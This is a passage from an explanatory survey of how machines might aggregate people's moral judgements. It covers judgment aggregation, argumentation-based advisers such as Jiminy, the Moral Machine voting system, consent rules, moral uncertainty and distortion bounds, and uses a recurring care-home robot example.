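|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, consented to, permitted | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
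| Safe, not consented to, not permitted | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not safe, consented to, not permitted | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Not safe, not consented to, not permitted | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three nearest sets are the answers that Ann, Ben and Carla gave, so the committee still needs a way to break the tie. It could always follow the same person, which violates anonymity, or always favour the same sentence, which violates neutrality.

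A larger committee may avoid the tie. Suppose two of seven members accept both conditions, three accept only safety and two accept only consent. Safety passes by five votes to two, consent passes by four to three, and permission fails by five to two. The nearest consistent set reverses the vote on consent, which was the closest of the three, and forbids the plan.

Now suppose the three members who accepted only safety decide that the plan is unsafe. The majority answers become "not safe", "consented to" and "not permitted". These are consistent, so the procedure adopts them. The committee now accepts that the resident consented, which it previously denied, although no member changed their view about consent. This violates independence. Endriss considers distance-based procedures arguably the most attractive type, but it would be hard to explain to the resident why votes about safety determined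 whether the committee accepted that he had consented.

### Computing the nearest answers

An answer set program for the distance-based procedure needs only the members' answers as facts, such as yes(ben,safe) and no(ben,consented), a list of the sentences, and these rules:

{ accept(S) } ← sentence(S).

← accept(permitted), not accept(safe).

← accept(permitted), not accept(consented).

← accept(safe), accept(consented), not accept(permitted).

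differ(I,S) ← yes(I,S), not accept(S).

differ(I,S) ← no(I,S), accept(S).

#minimize{ 1,I,S : differ(I,S) }.

The braces in the first line let the solver accept or reject each sentence. The next three lines have no conclusion, so the solver must discard any set of answers that meets their conditions. The "differ" rules record each disagreement between an individual I and the group, and the last line minimises the number of disagreements. The solver finds three best solutions for the committee, with four disagreements each.

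Ronald de Haan and Marija Slavkovik published an encoding of judgment aggregation in this language, and *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) adapts it to a rule called MaxEq, which minimises the gap between the person whose answers are furthest from the group's and the person whose answers are nearest. The program's optimal solutions correspond one to one with the rule's outcomes. For Ann, Ben and Carla, all four consistent sets tie under MaxEq, because each has a gap of 2.

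The premise-based procedure is easy to compute when the conclusions follow directly from the premises, because a program only has to count votes and apply the rule. Finding the nearest consistent set is much harder in general. Ten unconnected sentences allow 1,024 sets of answers, and thirty allow more than a billion. Deciding whether any consistent set lies within a given total distance is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* therefore looks for restricted ways of writing the constraint that make such problems manageable.

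An alternative that requires less computation is to consider only the sets of answers that people submitted and choose the one with the smallest total distance from the others. With nine residents, there are at most nine sets to compare. Endriss acknowledges that the procedure's name, the "distance-based generalised dictatorship", is off-putting, but recommends it as attractive and very easy to compute. It also guarantees consistency, because the group adopts one person's full set of answers.

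### Choosing a whole moral theory

In *Dialogues on Moral Theories* (2018), Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues also have the group choose between whole moral theories. Each theory is a set of rules with an ordering that determines which rule prevails when two conflict, and each has a utility for every agent and a total utility for the group. In a "moral dialogue", the agents propose theories, a choice function selects one, and the process repeats until nobody proposes anything.

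Their example has three agents, who are considering changes to the tax system:

| Theory | High earner | Tax evader | Low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, severe punishment for evasion | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Higher taxes on the rich, subsidies for the poor, shorter prison terms for tax fraud | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
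| Amnesty for evasion | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A choice function that maximises total utility selects severe punishment. Maximin, which selects the theory that is best for whoever is worst off under it, leads to shorter prison terms. Governatori and colleagues report that the Pareto choice is the amnesty, but by their definition all three proposals are Pareto optimal, because switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off. The amnesty is special only because it makes one agent, the tax evader, better off than under the current rules and harms nobody.

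They also state that if the current theory is always among the next proposals, the last theory in the dialogue is optimal among all those proposed. This is true for total utility and maximin but not for the Pareto choice. Suppose two agents start with a theory worth 3 to each of them, move to one worth 4 to the first and 0 to the second, and then move to one worth 2 to each. The Pareto choice allows each move because it helps one agent and hurts the other. But the agents end up with a theory worse for both than the one they started with.

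Another choice function draws a theory at random from the proposals, as a simple form of impartiality. An agent who submitted nine of the ten proposals would have a 90 per cent chance of success, so the draw is impartial between theories but not between people. The greater difficulty is that somebody has to pick the choice function before the dialogue starts, and in the tax example that choice determines whether the evader is severely punished or given an amnesty. Governatori and colleagues did not test their framework with people.

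### Jiminy and the smart home

In those dialogues, agents propose theories but do not answer each other's reasons. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) presents an architecture that compares reasons. Each stakeholder supplies norms, which are "if … then" rules labelled with the values they promote. The system chains norms into arguments and works out which arguments attack which.

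In their example, a smart home with internal cameras detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal where the family lives. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. Five arguments bear on whether to call the police:

| | Source | Argument | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | This is bad behaviour, so the home should alert the parents, and then it should not call the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
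| B | The law | This is illegal behaviour, so the home should call the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so the home should not report them unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Child | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal | None |
| E | The home's observations | The smoking is recreational | None |

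A and B attack each other because their conclusions conflict, and so do B and C. D attacks B's step from smoking to illegality, and E attacks D's assumption of a medical purpose.

An acceptable set of arguments contains no two that attack each other, and it counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members. Two sets, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, cannot be enlarged and remain acceptable. The home should call the police under the first set but not under the second. If the home had no evidence that the smoking was recreational, E would be removed, D would defeat B, and {A, C, D} would be the only acceptable set that could not be enlarged. The home would then have a clear answer without comparing values.

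With E present, the system has to choose between the two sets. Two of the three stakeholders oppose calling the police, but Liao and colleagues do not want a majority poll to settle moral questions. They compare the values behind each set instead, using an assumed order of importance that runs from legality at the top through responsibility, privacy, autonomy and good to consumers, down to health. They offer two ways of comparing sets of values:

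- Under the "democratic" principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other, it contains a value at least as important.
- Under the "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if the other contains some value that is no more important than anything in the first.

When the values are fully ranked, as here, the democratic principle compares only the most important value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the least important. The set {B, E} contains legality, so it wins under the democratic principle and the home calls the police. Both sets contain health, the least important value, so they tie under the elitist principle. If responsibility ranked above legality, the other set would win under the democratic principle.

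The home's explanation also depends on the order of values. It accepts B because it rejects A and C, and it rejects A and C because it accepts B, so only the order of values determines which side it accepts. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this order. They expect certification authorities to supply values and priorities for each kind of system, but suggest that users could set the order if the system is not critical. In cases like this, whoever sets the order can determine whether the home calls the police. The paper works through the example by hand and reports no trial with people.

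*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), a later version, drops the single order of values. To resolve a dilemma, the system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle it. It then pools their norms so that it can build arguments that combine norms from different stakeholders. If neither step resolves the dilemma, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in a given context, such as a rule that the law prevails when someone's life is in danger.

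In their example of a smart speaker, one of the manufacturer's norms is that registration in Norway counts as doing business legally there. A legal norm requires anyone doing business legally in Norway to comply with the EU's data protection regulation. The manufacturer's duty to comply follows only when the two stakeholders' norms are pooled. The argument for this duty conflicts with another of the manufacturer's norms, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a critical danger. As with the premise-based procedure, combining premises from several people can lead to a conclusion that none of them would have reached alone.

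Stakeholders must supply their norms in advance, so the system can handle only the situations they foresaw. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds that such methods often struggle in large environments where the consequences of an action are uncertain. His system therefore combines Jiminy-style advisers with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. He evaluated the system in simulated taxi environments and used several datasets to test a method for automatically extracting the advisers' arguments.

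### Middle grounds

In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) look for statements that could serve as common ground, even if those statements don't settle the decision. Their examples resemble the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a car should save in an accident. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, while another has the opposite preference.

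George and Ozaki assume that each person compares groups by the most important feature or combination of features, such as the number of children or the total number of humans, and moves to the next only if there is a tie. A set of statements is a middle ground if it meets five conditions:

1. It is consistent, and it is not true of every possible ranking of features.
2. If everyone's statements are consistent together, it is equivalent to all of them combined.
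3. Each of its statements is compatible with each single statement that anyone made.
4. Each of its statements follows from what at least one person said.
5. No stronger set meets the other four conditions.

Suppose we remove the dogs from the second group. The first person's preference implies the statement "one adult and four children are at least as good to save as two adults and three children", because she can only have preferred her group for its extra child. The statement is also compatible with the second person's preference, since he may have chosen his group for the dogs.

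However, he may also have chosen it for the extra adult, in which case he would reject the new statement. The third condition requires only that the statement not contradict any one thing he said, so a middle ground can contradict his statements taken together. Suppose one person would rather help Amir than Beth, and Chen than Dina, and another has both preferences reversed. Then "help Amir and Chen rather than Beth and Dina" follows from the first person's preferences. It is compatible with preferring Beth to Amir, since someone with that preference might care most about helping Chen, and with preferring Dina to Chen for a similar reason. It therefore belongs to a middle ground, although it contradicts the second person's two preferences combined. The opposite statement belongs to another middle ground. George and Ozaki use an abstract version of this case to prove that a middle ground need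 not be unique, but it also shows that a middle ground can simply repeat one side's conclusion.

Sometimes two people's principles leave no middle ground. Suppose one patient regards a treatment that only relieves pain as at least as good as one that relieves pain and prolongs life. Another regards a treatment that only prolongs life as at least as good as one that does both. In George and Ozaki's framework, these views imply that the first patient cares only about pain and the second only about length of life. Every informative comparison that follows from one patient's statement contradicts the other patient's statement.

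If people compare options by one feature at a time, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a middle ground exists. If they can also compare combinations of features, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent becomes NP-complete. George and Ozaki motivate their work with a survey about kidney allocation in which 289 participants disagreed about which patients should have priority. Their own results are theorems, and they did not test whether people who disagree would accept a formal middle ground.

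## Whose preferences does the machine combine, and how are they obtained?

Ann, Ben and Carla could vote on the care robot's plans only because somebody had put them on the committee and chosen the questions. A logical theory of a voting rule leaves out those decisions because the profile is given as a list of facts, but anyone who builds a real machine has to produce that list.

A machine may combine things other than people's preferences. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of aggregation. Social aggregation combines the preferences or judgements of different people. Value aggregation combines different considerations that bear on the same option, such as privacy and truthfulness. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possibilities that the machine cannot rule out, whether about the facts or about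 which moral theory is correct.

In one example, a program must decide whether to remove a social media post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child. The program needs value aggregation to weigh the child's dignity against the picture's historical importance. If it is unclear who will see the post or which value matters more, the program also needs uncertainty aggregation. If it polls people about what to do and they disagree, it needs social aggregation.

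Baum and Slavkovik require a value aggregation function to meet four conditions:

- It returns a single value unchanged.
- Adding a neutral value makes no difference.
- Adding a positive value raises the result.
- Raising one of the values never lowers the result.

A sum of real numbers meets all four conditions. An average does not, because adding a positive value of 2 to a single value of 4 lowers the average to 3. The conditions also rule out a bounded scale for the overall score, such as a mark out of ten, although the paper suggests scales such as −1 to 1. If the top of the scale is 1, an option whose only value is 1 must score 1, and adding another positive value would have to push the score above the top.

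A score still does not determine what is permitted. In the example, removing the post has one consideration in its favour and leaving it up has two. If an option needs at least two to be permitted, the program must leave the post up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, both options are forbidden.

Many researchers hope to avoid making moral decisions by leaving them to the public. Baum and Slavkovik reply that social aggregation only moves these decisions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see.

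### Three decisions before the first vote

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. The result depends on whose views count (standing), how designers identify those views (measurement), and how they combine them (aggregation). Designers have to make these decisions at the start. They could let the machine hold a vote on who may vote, but they would first have to decide who votes in it. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

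One of his examples is a driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. They benefit from speed, while everyone else bears the pollution, so the people with standing are those who gain the most from driving fast. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they taught it obscenities. Children under 15, about a quarter of living people, are another difficult case. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living, and nobody can survey them.

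Seth Baum considers three reasons for consulting society. Designers may think it fair that people have a say in decisions that affect them, they may want to avoid choosing an ethical view themselves, or they may expect a crowd to produce better results. His argument most weakens the wish to avoid choosing, because designers still have to choose the voters, the questions and the rule. The appeal to better results needs a standard of "better", and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. The appeal to fairness still holds in a weaker form, because a designer with an imperfect list of voters gives other people more say than one who consults nobody.

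One reply, which Seth Baum accepts, is that a fixed ethical theory does not avoid the problem of deciding who counts. The designers of a utilitarian program must also decide whether to include animals and future people in its sum. The sum in the care-home example included nine residents but not the nurses who would have to carry out the plan.

Another reply is that social choice theory can help designers make these decisions well. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should guide how AI developers handle conflicting human feedback. According to Baum and Slavkovik, they emphasise properties such as anonymity, strategy-proofness and independence of clones (adding near-copies of an option should not change the result). This helps with combining preferences, but it does not determine whose preferences should count. Baum and Slavkovik also doubt that anonymity is always right.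 If someone objects to nudity and wants her own phone to block it, a vote among all phone users would override her on a matter that should be hers to decide.

### A vote among 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that decides whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. They argued that a machine can make such decisions by aggregating people's opinions, without agreed ethical principles. Their data, from the Moral Machine website, contain 18,254,285 comparisons, each between two possible accidents, made by 1,303,778 people.

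The system describes each outcome x by 23 numbers. Twenty of them count the victims of each type, such as "female doctor" or "dog". The other three give the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether any pedestrians are crossing legally. The system then works in three steps.

1. *Learning.* For each voter i, the program finds a list of weights βᵢ, one for each number. The voter's utility for x is βᵢ·x, the weighted sum of the 23 numbers, plus random noise. The probability that she prefers x to z is Φ(βᵢ·(x − z)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the weighted sums are equal, this probability is 0.5, and if x is ahead by 1, it is about 0.84. The program chooses the weights that make her actual answers most probable.
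2. *Summary.* The program averages all the voters' weights to get a single list, β̄. It does this in advance because a car in an emergency cannot consult 1.3 million models.
3. *Decision.* The car computes β̄·x for each available outcome and chooses the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that most common voting rules would agree with the car, even though it does not seem to use one. Because of the noise, the summary model produces many different rankings of the outcomes, and we can treat the probability of each ranking as its share of an imaginary electorate. If x has a higher score than y, every ranking with x above y is at least as common as the same ranking with x and y exchanged. Any rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity, such as plurality or the Borda count, must then accept x if it accepts y. Instant-runoff voting is not monotonic, but it also chooses the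 outcome with the highest score here, apart from ties, because that outcome has the most first places in every round.

The theorem makes the choice between voting rules irrelevant, but it doesn't answer Seth Baum on aggregation, because the system has already aggregated the voters' preferences in the summary step. The score β̄·x is the average of the voters' learned utilities, so the car follows the utilitarian rule. Suppose a program had learned the utilities of the nine care-home residents. The average is 4.4 for plan a, 3.4 for b and 3.1 for c, so the summary model chooses a, and the common voting rules also choose a when applied to its imaginary electorate. But a Borda count over the nine residents' own models chooses b, with about 10.5 points against 8 for a and 8.5 for c.

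The averaging also requires utilities to be comparable across voters, but the website never asked how strongly anyone felt. The size of a voter's weights depends instead on how consistent her answers are. In the model, the noise is equally large for everyone, so someone whose answers follow a clear pattern gets larger weights, and therefore more influence on the average, than someone who wavers. Each voter made about 14 comparisons, which is few for estimating 23 weights. Usually some set of weights will fit all her answers, and enlarging those weights always improves the fit. The method therefore needs a limit on their size, but the paper doesn't state one.

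Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning step on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The learned models produced the correct winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 per cent with 100. On the Moral Machine data, they tested the summary step by comparing its choices with a Borda count over the learned models of individual voters. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so conflicts like the one in the care home seem to have been uncommon. These agreement rates show how closely the shortcut matches the full count, but not how often the car would do what the 1.3 million people wanted, which the researchers acknowledge they do not know.

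This system used the preferences of whoever visited the website. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, and ask whether a car should consider gender and profession at all. Some of them later applied the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides where to send donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. This is a much better use of the method, since the voters know the work and are affected by the results.

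### Ethical constraints on a vote

A majority can prefer something wrong, so *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) proposes combining preference aggregation with ethical principles written as logical constraints. A hard constraint removes every option that violates it. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, so good enough consequences may override it. When the effects of the machine's actions are uncertain, the paper suggests limiting the probability that they violate a principle.

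They also ask whether a system could represent its ethical principles as the preferences of an extra "dummy" voter. One danger is that the other voters can outvote it. In the care home example, plan b wins the Borda count with 11 points against 8 for each of the others. Suppose a principle forbids b, and the dummy ranks a first, c second and b last. The totals become 10 for a, 9 for c and 11 for b, so b still wins. A hard constraint would remove b before the vote, and c would then beat a by five votes to four. Giving the dummy enough ballots to prevail would effectively make it a hard constraint.

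Greene and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not build the system. They warned that even a simple rule such as "don't kill" does not specify which movements a machine must avoid, and that applying it may require something like general intelligence. Who gets a say also matters for constraints, because the person who writes a hard constraint has more power than any voter.

### Consent instead of a winner

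The people affected could set the limits themselves. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options have a group's consent. Each voter gives a utility to every option and says which ones she finds acceptable. Each rule returns every option that passes, which may be all of them or none, and somebody else later chooses among them.

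They give three reasons to withhold consent: too few people accept the option, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a decisively better option exists. A simple approval threshold deals with the first reason. For the second, they define the "disapproval veto core". A coalition S, out of n voters, blocks an option x if all its members find x unacceptable and

share of the options that every member of S prefers to x > 1 − |S|/n.

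The larger a coalition is, therefore, the less it needs to dislike an option to block it. Suppose each care-home resident accepts a plan if it is worth at least 5 to her. Four residents accept only a, and the other five accept b and c. The four prefer both other plans, two thirds of the options, to c. This is more than 1 − 4/9 = 5/9, so they can block c. They prefer only a to b, and one third is less than 5/9, so b survives. The other five can block a because they prefer both b and c to it.

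The veto core can include options that hardly anyone accepts, so Dong and colleagues also propose an "approval-weighted" version, which replaces n in the formula with the number of people who accept x. An option then needs the approval of at least half the voters. Five people accept plan b, and one third is more than 1 − 4/5 = 1/5, so the four residents can now block b as well.

| Plan | Accepted by | Majority threshold | Veto core | Approval-weighted veto core |
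|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | Fails | Blocked | Blocked |
| b | 5 | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| c | 5 | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

The approval-weighted version leaves the care home without a plan. This is a defensible answer to the question of consent, but the machine would need another way to care for the residents overnight. If the four residents lowered their standards and accepted b too, everyone would accept b, so the third reason would exclude a and c. To apply all three reasons, the paper uses a second rule, based on pairwise majorities, after the approval-weighted rule.

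Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. One contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, the majority threshold approved at least one response that the veto core would have blocked. In 52, the veto core approved a response that fewer than half of the people accepted. The approval-weighted version did neither, as the theorems guarantee.

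In two of the other datasets, nobody gave or withheld consent. For kidney allocation, the researchers took weights from a survey of 301 people and counted a person as accepting a recipient if their computed utility for that recipient was positive. For the Moral Machine data, they also derived approvals from learned weights. A person who prefers one accident to another has not consented to either, so a real machine would need to get these approvals from the people themselves.

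### Values as voters

A designer can use the same voting rules to combine values. In *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023) imagine choosing among three recommendation programs for a job website. They object that numbers assigned to values can be arbitrary, so they use each criterion only to rank the programs. An answer set program then combines the rankings.

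| Value | Criterion | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Few categories of data | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Privacy | Little sensitive data | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Privacy | Small-scale processing | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Fairness | Between genders | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Fairness | Between races | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Fairness | Between items recommended | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Performance | Fit of the recommendations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

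The criteria act as voters under Copeland's rule, which gives an option one point for every rival it beats in a pairwise majority and half a point for every tie. The program first combines the criteria within each value and then combines the three values. The designer can give some criteria priority over others. Taheri and colleagues try four ways of prioritising privacy, fairness and performance. In their published results, Program 1 wins outright in two cases and ties for first in the other two, although by their own formula it should win all four outright.

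The paper calls its formula for priorities lexicographic, which normally means that a lower criterion breaks ties left by a higher one. As printed, however, the formula uses only the criteria with the highest priority. For privacy, the highest-priority criterion is sensitive data, on which Programs 1 and 3 are tied. The number of data categories should break the tie in favour of Program 3, which uses two while Program 1 uses three, but the formula leaves the programs tied.

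Treating values as voters raises the question of standing again, because somebody has to decide which criteria get a vote and how to group them. The method avoids arbitrary numbers, but an equally arbitrary grouping can decide the result. If all seven criteria had equal votes, Programs 1 and 3 would tie for first place, since each would be ahead on three criteria and they would be level on sensitive data. Program 1 wins outright only because the designer put three of the criteria under privacy and gave performance, which has a single criterion, as much weight as privacy.

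### Moral theories as voters

A machine may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, treat each theory as a voter. The theory gives each action a number for how good or bad it is, called its choiceworthiness, and the machine has a credence in each theory, which serves as the weight of its vote. The most influential proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

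score(a) = Σₜ credence(t) × t(a),

where t(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a under theory t. The formula that Baum and Slavkovik give for uncertainty aggregation extends this sum to cover uncertainty about the facts as well.

In the running example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms in a burning building. The right room contains one collapsed person, and the left room has a 0.5 probability of containing four people. A utilitarian theory ranks the left room higher because the expected number of people saved there is two. A duty-based theory ranks the right room higher because the robot has an almost absolute duty to help the person it can see.

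| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Duty-based theory | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right room, although it has 99 per cent credence in the theory that favours the left one. This is the problem of fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence dominates the decision because it assigns enormous stakes. With these numbers, the duty-based theory determines the choice whenever its credence is above about one in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues formally define fanaticism and prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the greatest possible degree.

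As alternatives, they propose removing the most extreme evaluations before averaging, or choosing the action with the highest weighted median. They prove that the median rule is not fanatical at all. For the robot, the median is −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. But the median can stay the same when stakes that ought to matter change. With two theories, the one with more than half the credence always determines the choice. If the robot's credence in the utilitarian theory were 0.51, it would still go left, even if this were 9,000 units worse according to a theory with credence 0.49. A weighted vote between the theories' rankings would give the same answer, since rankings do not include the stakes.

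The calculation also assumes that all the theories share a scale. If we divided both of the duty-based theory's numbers by 10,000, its ranking of the rooms would stay the same, but maximising expected choiceworthiness would send the robot left. Szabo and colleagues reply that designers cannot rescale such differences away, because some moral views treat the stakes as extreme. International law, for example, prohibits torture whatever the consequences. This describes those views fairly, but it does not explain why the number should be −10,000 rather than −100.

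Szabo and colleagues define a theory's credence as the extent to which a society advocates it. The robot has little credence in the duty-based theory because most of its stakeholders are utilitarians. The designers must therefore still decide whose opinions count and how to measure them before the robot can combine the theories.

### Looking for preferences in a physical world

These methods all begin with a list of people, values or theories. A more ambitious approach starts from a description of the physical world and works out who has preferences and what those preferences are. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), Caspar Oesterheld attempts this for preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences. His model worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules.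 In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

Nothing in such a grid is labelled as a person, so the definition has to extract preferences from patterns of cells. Oesterheld uses Bayesian inference for this. In general, to infer a utility function u from some behaviour b, we start with a prior probability P(u) for each candidate and apply Bayes' rule:

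P(u | b) = P(b | u) × P(u) / P(b).

If a pattern repeatedly moves towards food, a utility function that values food becomes more probable, because such a function makes that behaviour more likely. In principle, such a definition could settle both whose preferences count and how to measure them, since anything whose behaviour revealed preferences could be included.

Oesterheld describes the formalisation as a first step that is not immediately applicable. Searching every possibility would be infeasible even in a tiny world. A ten-by-ten grid of on-off cells has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states and as many groups of cells that might form someone's body. There are far more candidate utility functions than states, because each function assigns a number to every state.

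Faster computers would not remove the need to choose the prior probabilities. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies may want to be near the light, or it may be a bad navigator that wants to fly straight. Both explanations fit its behaviour, so the conclusion about what the moth wants depends on the prior probability of each.

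## What is lost when preferences are recorded as rankings or as numbers?

Suppose the care home has settled whose preferences count and has an accurate ranking from each of its nine residents. The rankings still do not determine which plan has the greatest total utility. Each row of the table below gives utilities that fit the same nine rankings. The first row gives the original utilities. In the second, the four residents who rank a first like b almost as much. In the third, those four hardly care which plan they get, while the three who rank c first care a great deal.

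| Table | Four residents (a, b, c) | Three residents (a, b, c) | Two residents (a, b, c) | Totals (a, b, c) | Utilitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 5, 6 | 0, 6, 5 | 40, 31, 28 | a |
| Second | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 5, 6 | 0, 6, 5 | 40, 63, 28 | b |
| Third | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 10 | 0, 6, 5 | 8, 19, 40 | c |

Any of the three plans can therefore be the utilitarian choice. If a theory contains the rankings and the utilitarian definition but no utilities, each plan wins in some of its models, so the theory does not entail that any particular plan wins. A better theorem prover would not help, because the axioms do not contain the information needed to pick a plan.

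Instant-runoff voting picks c in all three cases because it uses only the rankings. In the third table, c is the best plan, but in the second, b's total is 63/28 = 2.25 times c's.

### Distortion

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed in 2006 that we judge a voting rule by how large this factor can get. A rule's *distortion* is the worst case, over all profiles and all utilities that fit them, of

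(greatest total utility of any option) / (total utility of the option the rule picks).

A rule that always found the best option would have a distortion of 1. Without some limit on the utilities, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a maximum distortion. If the four residents each valued plan a at 10,000, instant-runoff voting would still pick c, even though a's total utility would be more than 1,400 times as large. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that rankings without such limits carry little information about total utility.

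The usual limit is the unit-sum assumption, which makes each person's utilities add up to 1. Every resident's utilities in the first table add up to 11, so dividing them by 11 satisfies the assumption. The ambiguity remains, because if we rescale the other two tables so that everyone's utilities also add up to 11, the second still favours b and the third still favours c.

Requiring each person's values to sum to 1 makes it possible to bound distortion. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for plurality's bound. With n people and m options, at least n/m people rank the plurality winner first. Each person's favourite is worth at least 1/m to her, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². No rule that picks its winner without chance can improve on this by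 more than a constant factor. The Borda count has no finite bound. With four or more options, it can pick one that nobody ranks first. If everyone values only their first choice, that winner's total is zero.

We can also work out the worst case for the care home's own nine rankings under the unit-sum assumption.

| Plan | Rule that picks it | Worst case for the plan | Its total | Best total | Ratio |
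|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Plurality | The four value all plans equally, the three value only c, and the two value b and c equally | 4/3 | 16/3 | 4 |
| c | Instant-runoff voting | The three value all plans equally, the four value only a, and the two value only b | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| b | Borda count, pairwise majority | The two value all plans equally, the four value only a, and the three value only c | 2/3 | 14/3 | 7 |

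By this standard the machine should choose plan a, the last choice of five residents, and the Condorcet winner, plan b, has the worst guarantee. But plan b does so badly only if all seven residents who rank it second get nothing from it, which is an odd assumption to base the choice on. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes instead that votes are partly random and that stronger preferences are more likely to show up in them. The Borda count and Copeland's rule then have identical upper bounds on distortion, and plurality does worse because it still suffers from spoilers, extra options that split the vote. How distortion ranks the voting rules thus depends heavily on what we assume about the voters.

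Drawing lots reduces the worst case from order m² to order √m, if we count the expected total. Craig Boutilier and colleagues found a simple lottery that nearly achieves this. Half the time, it picks among all the options with equal probability. Otherwise, it picks an option with probability proportional to its score, where a first place counts 1, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on. In the care home, plan a has a 34 per cent chance and the others have 33 per cent each. The guarantee holds, but these chances are so nearly equal that the residents might see little point in ranking the plans.

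### Preferences as distances

The bounds are much better if preferences come from distances. Metric distortion models people and options as points in a space, where an option is worse for a person the farther away it is. The aim is to choose the option with the smallest total distance to all the people. Nobody knows the distances, so a rule has to do well for every arrangement of points that fits the rankings.

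Suppose one person prefers x, another prefers y, and a rule that uses only their rankings picks x. The first person might be halfway between the two options and the second exactly at y. If x and y are one unit apart, the two people's total distance from x is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 and their total distance from y is 1/2, so the total for x is three times the total for y. The same can happen if the rule picks y. No rule that avoids chance can therefore guarantee a ratio below 3, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah found one in 2020 that guarantees 3. The survey by Anshelevich and colleagues puts this worst-case ratio, called distortion, between orders √(log m) and log m for the single transferable vote with m options, so its guarantee gets slowly worse as options are added.

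With lotteries, the best known guarantee was 2.5 until August 2026, when Shah (2026) lowered it to 2.1441 in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. In September, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*. No lottery based on rankings can guarantee less than about 2.1126, so little further improvement is possible.

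Cai and colleagues also note that a Condorcet winner is never more than three times as costly as the best option. Plan b is therefore a safe choice under this assumption, although it had the worst guarantee in the care home under the unit-sum assumption. Shah notes that rules designed for one of the two models can perform poorly in the other, though some do nearly as well as possible in both.

Representing preferences as distances is natural for political opinions but requires strong assumptions in a care home. If one resident is close to both plan b and plan c, then the two plans must be close to each other, and nobody else can care much which one they get. A resident who is content with either plan would therefore be evidence that the choice matters little to her neighbour, even though the neighbour might be allergic to a medicine in one of them.

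### Asking for a few numbers

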